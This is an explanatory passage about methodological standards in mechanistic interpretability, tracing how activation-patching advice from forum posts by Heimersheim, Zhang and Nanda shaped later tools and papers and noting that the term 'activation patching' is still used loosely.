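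The field's youth is a weaker explanation for missing error bars and benchmarks. Researchers already knew how to provide them, and the causal tracing paper included both in 2022, before most of the posts appeared. Nanda also added a systematic benchmark when he and his co-authors turned the Othello post into a paper. A change of format, more time and more collaborators were enough to produce it. So informal publishing probably explains much of this missing evidence, while the field's youth better explains why researchers in both formats chose unreliable methods or drew conclusions their tests could not support.

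The new rules came from people who had also published on the forums. In 2023, Heimersheim posted an analysis on the Alignment Forum of how a small model completes Python documentation, and Zhang and Nanda used that task as one of their test cases.

Some of their advice now appears in ordinary practice. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbots' answers, supports patching in both directions and cites Heimersheim's guide. According to *PatchLens* (2026), researchers normally test many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its patching results, calculated by resampling the prompts 1,000 times.

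The terminology is less settled. *PatchBench* (2026) tests four methods on four models and tunes their settings on separate data, but it uses the term "activation patching" for forms of steering.
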